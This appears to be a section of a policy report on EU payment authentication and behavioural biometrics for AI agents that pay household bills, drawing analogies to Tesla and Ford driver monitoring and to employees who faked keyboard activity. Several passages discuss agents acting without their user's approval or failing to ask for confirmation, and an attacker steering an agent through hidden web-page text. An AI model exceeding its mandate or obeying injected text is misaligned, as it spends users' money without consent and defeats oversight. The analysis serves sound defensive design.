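In the EU, behaviour can count as one of the two factors in "strong customer authentication", which online payments normally require. The factors must come from different categories: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are. The European Banking Authority's 2019 opinion put typing rhythm and the angle of a phone in the last category, provided that the system has a "very low probability" of accepting the wrong person, though the rules set no numerical threshold.

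A consultant later asked whether typing rhythm could provide half of the decision and device or location data the other half. He thought typing too unproven to stand alone and feared that fraudsters would exploit a blurred boundary. The EBA replied that the biometric factor must meet the standard by itself. It allows banks to use location and browser data as additional security, but not to count them towards the factor. Many behavioural systems perform well enough as one signal among several, but even the best typing system that Parkinson and colleagues tested could hardly meet the standard alone.

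The same rules include dynamic linking, the closest legal counterpart to BIND. For an online payment that needs strong authentication, the bank must tell the customer the amount and payee and create an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. This is a strong defence against an agent changing the payee after approval, but not against a customer approving the wrong payee without reading. Banks may skip strong authentication for payees on a customer's trusted list. If the electricity company is on that list, the agent might be able to pay it without new input from the customer.

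A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this framework, but it is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. As of 2 November, the text still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. *Ue*, a report from the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor on the day of the vote, says the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication. Even if the EU published it in December 2026, the current rules would stand until at least June 2028. The European Banking Authority does not systematically review its published answers when the law changes, so banks should not assume that its answer on typing rhythm will still hold under the new regulation.

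The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a person to pay attention. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. A behavioural match would satisfy none of these requirements. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name.

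The date probably makes no difference to the bill-paying case, because paying a household bill is not on that list. The list also exempts biometric systems whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. The Act's duties for users of AI systems also do not cover personal, non-professional use, so they would not require the customer to supervise the agent. *AI Identity* adds that the Act does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate.

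The Act's high-risk list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. A bank's system that used typing or touch to judge whether a customer meant to approve a payment could arguably fit that definition, so it might come closer to being high-risk than the agent does.

### The privacy objection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, includes behavioural characteristics in its definition of biometric data if they can uniquely identify a person or confirm that identification. It forbids processing such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This rule probably covers comparing a customer's typing with a stored profile, but probably not a detector that only distinguishes people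 from software. Such a detector identifies nobody, although the data it collects may still be personal.

A bank cannot easily rely on consent, because customers must be free to refuse. If it closed the account of anyone who declined a typing profile, it would struggle to show that the others had agreed freely. It would therefore need to offer another way to authenticate, which an impostor could choose instead.

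Another questioner raised the privacy objection to the EBA's opinion. They warned that banks and their suppliers might monitor how customers type and navigate by installing software on devices whose makers had deliberately blocked such access. They proposed scoring the customer's device, phone number and account activity instead. In its answer, the EBA accepted scores based on "behavioural processes created by the body", subject to the GDPR, but did not extend this to account activity. A bank can therefore use the less intrusive data to look for fraud but cannot count it as an authentication factor, which gives banks a reason to collect the more intrusive data.

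Banks have a serious counterargument. A password checked at login does not stop a thief who takes over the session ten minutes later, but background scoring might catch that thief without troubling the customer. Fraud also invades privacy, since the thief can read the victim's statements.

Still, the profile is itself a security risk. Customers can replace a stolen password in a minute, but they can't easily change how they type. Tey and colleagues trained attackers who had the victim's full profile to imitate the victim's typing almost perfectly. A typing record can also hint at a tremor or fatigue, which the bank doesn't need to know about.

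Delegation weakens the banks' argument further. When an agent carries out most of a task, the bank has less behaviour to check and gains less security from each profile, while the risk to a customer whose profile is stolen stays the same. To make up for the missing input, a bank might want to track the customer's gaze or record activity in other windows, which would be far more intrusive than timing how they type a password. Such monitoring would be hard to justify if an approval on the customer's phone, showing the payee and amount, protected the payment better and collected less data. Matching behaviour on the phone itself would partly answer the objection, because the profile would never leave the device. The bank would receive only the result of the match and would have to rely on the phone that sent it.

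## Which imitation results apply to supervised agents

Whether a behavioural profile justifies its privacy risk depends partly on the kind of deception the bank needs to detect. The imitation experiments mostly tested impostors trying to pass as a particular user. A bank whose customers delegate payments must also consider that an agent may act without its user's approval, and that a user may pretend to be supervising the agent.

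| Condition | Imitation experiments | Outsider posing as the user | Agent acting without approval | User who wants to appear to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | An impostor | An impostor | Perhaps nobody, or whoever misled the agent | The user, who saves time or effort |
| Behavioural data held | Anything from none to the victim's full profile | Anything in the same range | Whatever passes through the agent's software | None needed, since the behaviour is their own |
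| Source of the input | Hands, a robot or software | Hands or software | Software | Often the user's own hands |
| Input scored | From one 0.8-second press to eight swipes or a password | An approval, a PIN or a password | None from the user, unless the bank asks for an approval | An occasional approval, with long gaps |
| Part of control claimed | Identity | Identity, and through it authorisation | Authorisation | Attention, and sometimes presence |

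The last three columns are inferences, because nobody in the imitation experiments was supervising an agent.

### An outsider posing as the user

This case is the closest to the experiments. A match score depends on the new sample and the stored profile, and having an agent do the rest of the task changes neither. The main finding about human imitators, that a match does not rule out someone who has studied the user, therefore applies directly.

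The success rates of imitation attacks apply to supervised agents only by analogy, because they depend on the system, its threshold and how much behaviour it scores. A person supervising an agent may give the bank only a tap, and Khan and colleagues left taps out of their experiment. Ling and colleagues tested a thumb press, which is closer to an approval, but only eight people tried to imitate it.

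The value of a match also depends on how many impostors bother to imitate. Khan and colleagues set their systems so that the phone's owner passed 80% of the time. On the weakest of the three, 4% of ordinary impostors passed, so a match was 20 times as likely from the owner as from an ordinary impostor. Practised imitators passed on their first attempt about 73% of the time across the three systems, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one impostor in ten has practised. The share of impostors accepted would then be

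0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 73% ≈ 11%,

and the ratio would be about 7. The real proportion is unknown, and these experiments could not have measured it because the researchers recruited the attackers.

A real impostor, such as a flatmate, has also had far longer to watch the customer than any of the recruited volunteers had, and has more to gain. But a flatmate gets no feedback on how close an imitation is, so the touch attackers who only watched a video are probably a better guide than the trained typists.

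Experiments with replayed or generated behaviour apply only if the outsider controls the software that records the input or sends it to the bank. That is a reasonable assumption for a laptop infected with malware, but much less so for a separate phone that the agent cannot reach. The results on detecting automation do not apply to an impostor who acts by hand. None of these results apply to an outsider who gives instructions to the agent and never touches the bank's page, because the bank has no sample to compare.

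### An agent acting without its user's approval

An agent that exceeds its instructions does not usually need to imitate anyone, because it already has the access its user gave it. In the Muse sale on Facebook Marketplace, nobody had posed as the user, and the question was what the user had authorised. In OpenAI's confirmation tests, Operator failed by not asking for confirmation when it should have. When an agent fails to ask, the bank has no behavioural sample to accept or reject, so a false acceptance rate does not measure such failures.

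The measurements of agents in the browser apply directly, but only to whether software produced the input. Software would also produce the input for an approved payment.

The experiments with generated mouse movements apply by analogy, and only if the bank treats a matching gesture as approval and software on the agent's side can supply one. Tan and colleagues assumed that malware had recorded the victim's movements. An agent on the customer's own computer might hold similar data, but an agent in a remote browser would normally have data only on what the customer did in that browser. An attacker who misled the agent with hidden text on a web page might know nothing about how the customer types or moves a mouse.

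None of those experiments had an AI agent imitate its own user, so any success rate for this case would be a guess. The nearest evidence is the Munich study's test of replayed mouse movements, but it examined whether an agent could pass as human, not as a particular customer.

Results on human imitators and touchscreen robots do not apply, because nothing physical touches the customer's device. They would become relevant if the bank required approval on a separate phone, because the payment would fail without that approval and anyone trying to fake it would be an outsider posing as the user.

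### A user who wants to appear to be supervising

When the enrolled user is typing or tapping but may not be paying attention, the match score is correct, and a better system would only produce a stronger match. False acceptance rates and defences against mimicry do not apply to this case because nobody is impersonating the user.

The students who retyped ChatGPT's answers are a useful analogy because their typing was also genuine. The studies of people supervising coding agents are closer in setting, but their participants were not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive supervisor would presumably be harder to detect, but this is an inference.

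Some users have a reason to fake their presence. An employee may have to certify that they reviewed an agent's work, or a customer may tire of an agent that pauses whenever they look away. The best records of people in comparable positions come from cars and offices. Some of these people deliberately faked their presence, but many more were inattentive while a monitoring system accepted them.

### Drivers whom the car treated as attentive

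A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The user of a supervised agent has much the same role. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating why cars using Autopilot, Tesla's partly automated driving system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the notice that closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

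- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that let the driver do very little.

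These figures are not a count of drivers who set out to fool the car. Even in the first group, which is the most relevant to attention, the driver may have been daydreaming. The notice also doesn't include how often drivers used Autopilot attentively and without incident, so nobody can calculate from it how often the monitoring was wrong.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla acknowledged that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that, depending on the car's hardware, made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when the driver switched on automatic steering. The update could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show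 that they were taking responsibility.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the vehicles (98.8%) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it shows only that the software was installed. NHTSA doubted almost from the start whether the update worked, and in April 2024 it opened a second investigation on the day it closed the first. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. It adds that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

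Drivers still seem to fall asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News had found 43 videos that appear to show this, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when drivers interfere with them. Videos that people chose to film and post cannot show how common the problem is, and nobody has confirmed that every driver in them was asleep.

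### From hands to eyes

An early criticism of driver monitoring could also apply to typing rhythm. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune (2022) that a driver can easily have a hand on the wheel and be "completely disengaged from driving". He said that checking the hands measures only a physical position.

A camera that follows the driver's eyes should come closer to measuring attention. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, has one. Two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at over 70 miles an hour in early 2024, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the driver in San Antonio had been looking repeatedly at the car's infotainment screen, and that the driver in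 Philadelphia had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

The board found that Ford's monitoring required too little evidence of attention. A brief glance at the road restarted its distraction timer, so it did not account for how short distractions added up. It also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight. The board did not find that either driver had tried to deceive the system.

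Those two weaknesses have close counterparts in supervising an agent, though this is an inference. A customer who occasionally looks at the payment page may never read the payee's name, and a customer who is facing the screen may be looking at another window.

The findings leave open the possibility that attention can be monitored effectively. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars detect distraction that builds up over a longer period and distinguish real glances at the road from other forward glances. It also asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have driver monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse. It noted that Europe's car-safety programme and an American insurers' institute already used stricter tests. Better systems may be much more effective, though they still need a camera pointed at the person's face.

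### Employees who simulated activity

Workplace records are better evidence of deliberate deception. In May 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth- and investment-management unit. The bank said in regulatory disclosures that they had simulated keyboard activity, creating an "impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024).

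British police forces have published more detail. A misconduct hearing found that a former Durham detective had faked activity for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in, on 12 days in the winter of 2024–25. HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025) reports that he would have been dismissed if he had not already resigned. A Wiltshire officer on a domestic-abuse team did something similar on 12 days in the summer of 2025. Wiltshire 999s reports that the panel found all 13 allegations proven. She had also resigned, and was to be added to the list of people barred from policing.

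The largest of these investigations was at Greater Manchester Police, which announced in October 2025 that 26 officers, staff and contractors faced misconduct investigations over abnormal keystroke activity. The force withdrew their permission to work from home while it investigated, and said that their line managers would face closer scrutiny. A later statement carried by About Manchester gave the number as 28.

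Two of the force's quarterly lists, *GMP Misconduct Outcome's Oct* and *GMP Misconduct Outcome's April* (2026), give the results:

| Quarter | Cases | Dismissed | Would have been dismissed if still employed | Final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| April–June 2026 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The first row differs slightly from the statement in About Manchester that four people had been dismissed and two more had resigned. The force may have counted people who left before their hearings as dismissed. Either way, 13 of these 14 cases ended in dismissal or a finding that would have led to it.

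Employers noticed all of these cases, so the cases cannot show how many others were missed. The keystroke records alone did not decide them either. Police Professional's *'Deceitful' officer dismissed for pretending to work* (2026) reports that an Avon and Somerset sergeant's unusually high keystroke counts prompted an investigation, and a hearing in February 2026 decided the case. Greater Manchester Police likewise said it would act where it could prove that the behaviour was deliberate. Abnormal input may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty keyboard.

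The records also concern a cruder measure than behavioural biometrics. Employers checked whether the computer was receiving input, and there are no reports that any of them compared that input with a typing profile. Such a comparison might well have exposed some of this activity sooner, because the input would not have resembled the employee's normal typing. But it would not have detected an employee who sat at the keyboard typing messages to friends. The dismissals are therefore direct evidence that input does not prove presence, but only an analogy for whether a person who is present is paying attention.

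### How far the analogy goes

The most obvious objection is that the customer has no reason to fake supervision. An employer pays for an employee's time, and a driver who looks away endangers strangers, but a customer who neglects an agent managing their electricity bill mostly risks their own money.

The objection is a good reason to expect little deliberate faking in ordinary household payments, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay attentive. Drivers have more at stake than bank customers, because they could die in a crash, yet some still stopped watching the road once the automation seemed to be working well.

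A bank could also create the missing motive to fake supervision by refunding mistaken payments only to customers who appeared to have been supervising. Responsibility may be hard to assign so neatly anyway, because a duty to supervise does not necessarily move all of the liability to the supervisor. PBS reports that a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, although the driver was supposed to be supervising, and awarded the victims more than $240 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and the verdict sets no rule for banks.

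The analogy is much stronger when someone uses an agent at work. For example, a bookkeeper may have to review the supplier payments that an agent prepares. The money belongs to the employer, the review is dull, and the bookkeeper may have a target to meet. The police staff and bank employees simulated activity under similar conditions.

Timing also makes an agent easier to supervise than a car. A car's supervisor has to respond within seconds at 70 miles an hour, so the maker has to monitor attention continuously. An agent can stop before a payment and wait until tomorrow, so the customer needs to be attentive only when approving it. The failures of driver monitoring are therefore relevant mainly to designs that try to establish attention throughout a task, such as watch mode.

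Even so, the bank has less information than the car did. Ford's camera had a view of the driver's face, and investigators had a record of where the San Antonio driver was looking during the last five seconds, according to the NTSB's final report. If that was not enough to prompt a timely warning, a few taps are unlikely to be. This is again an inference, and the comparison is not entirely fair, because part of the problem was how Ford used the information.

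NHTSA's central criticism of Autopilot was that it required too little of the driver for how much the automation could do. That criticism may apply to agents more readily than any of the agency's crash figures. By the same reasoning, weak evidence of supervision may be acceptable for an agent that can pay one company up to €90, but not for one that can empty the account.

Accidents are also easier to investigate than bad payments, yet the road-safety agencies still lacked data. The NTSB found that Ford was slow to learn of crashes involving its own system, and that the national database probably missed some. It recommended that cars record when partial automation is on and what alerts the driver receives. A similar record for a payment would show when the agent asked for approval, what it displayed and when the answer came. After a disputed payment, this could show whether the right account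 number had been on the screen, though it would not prove that the customer had read the request.
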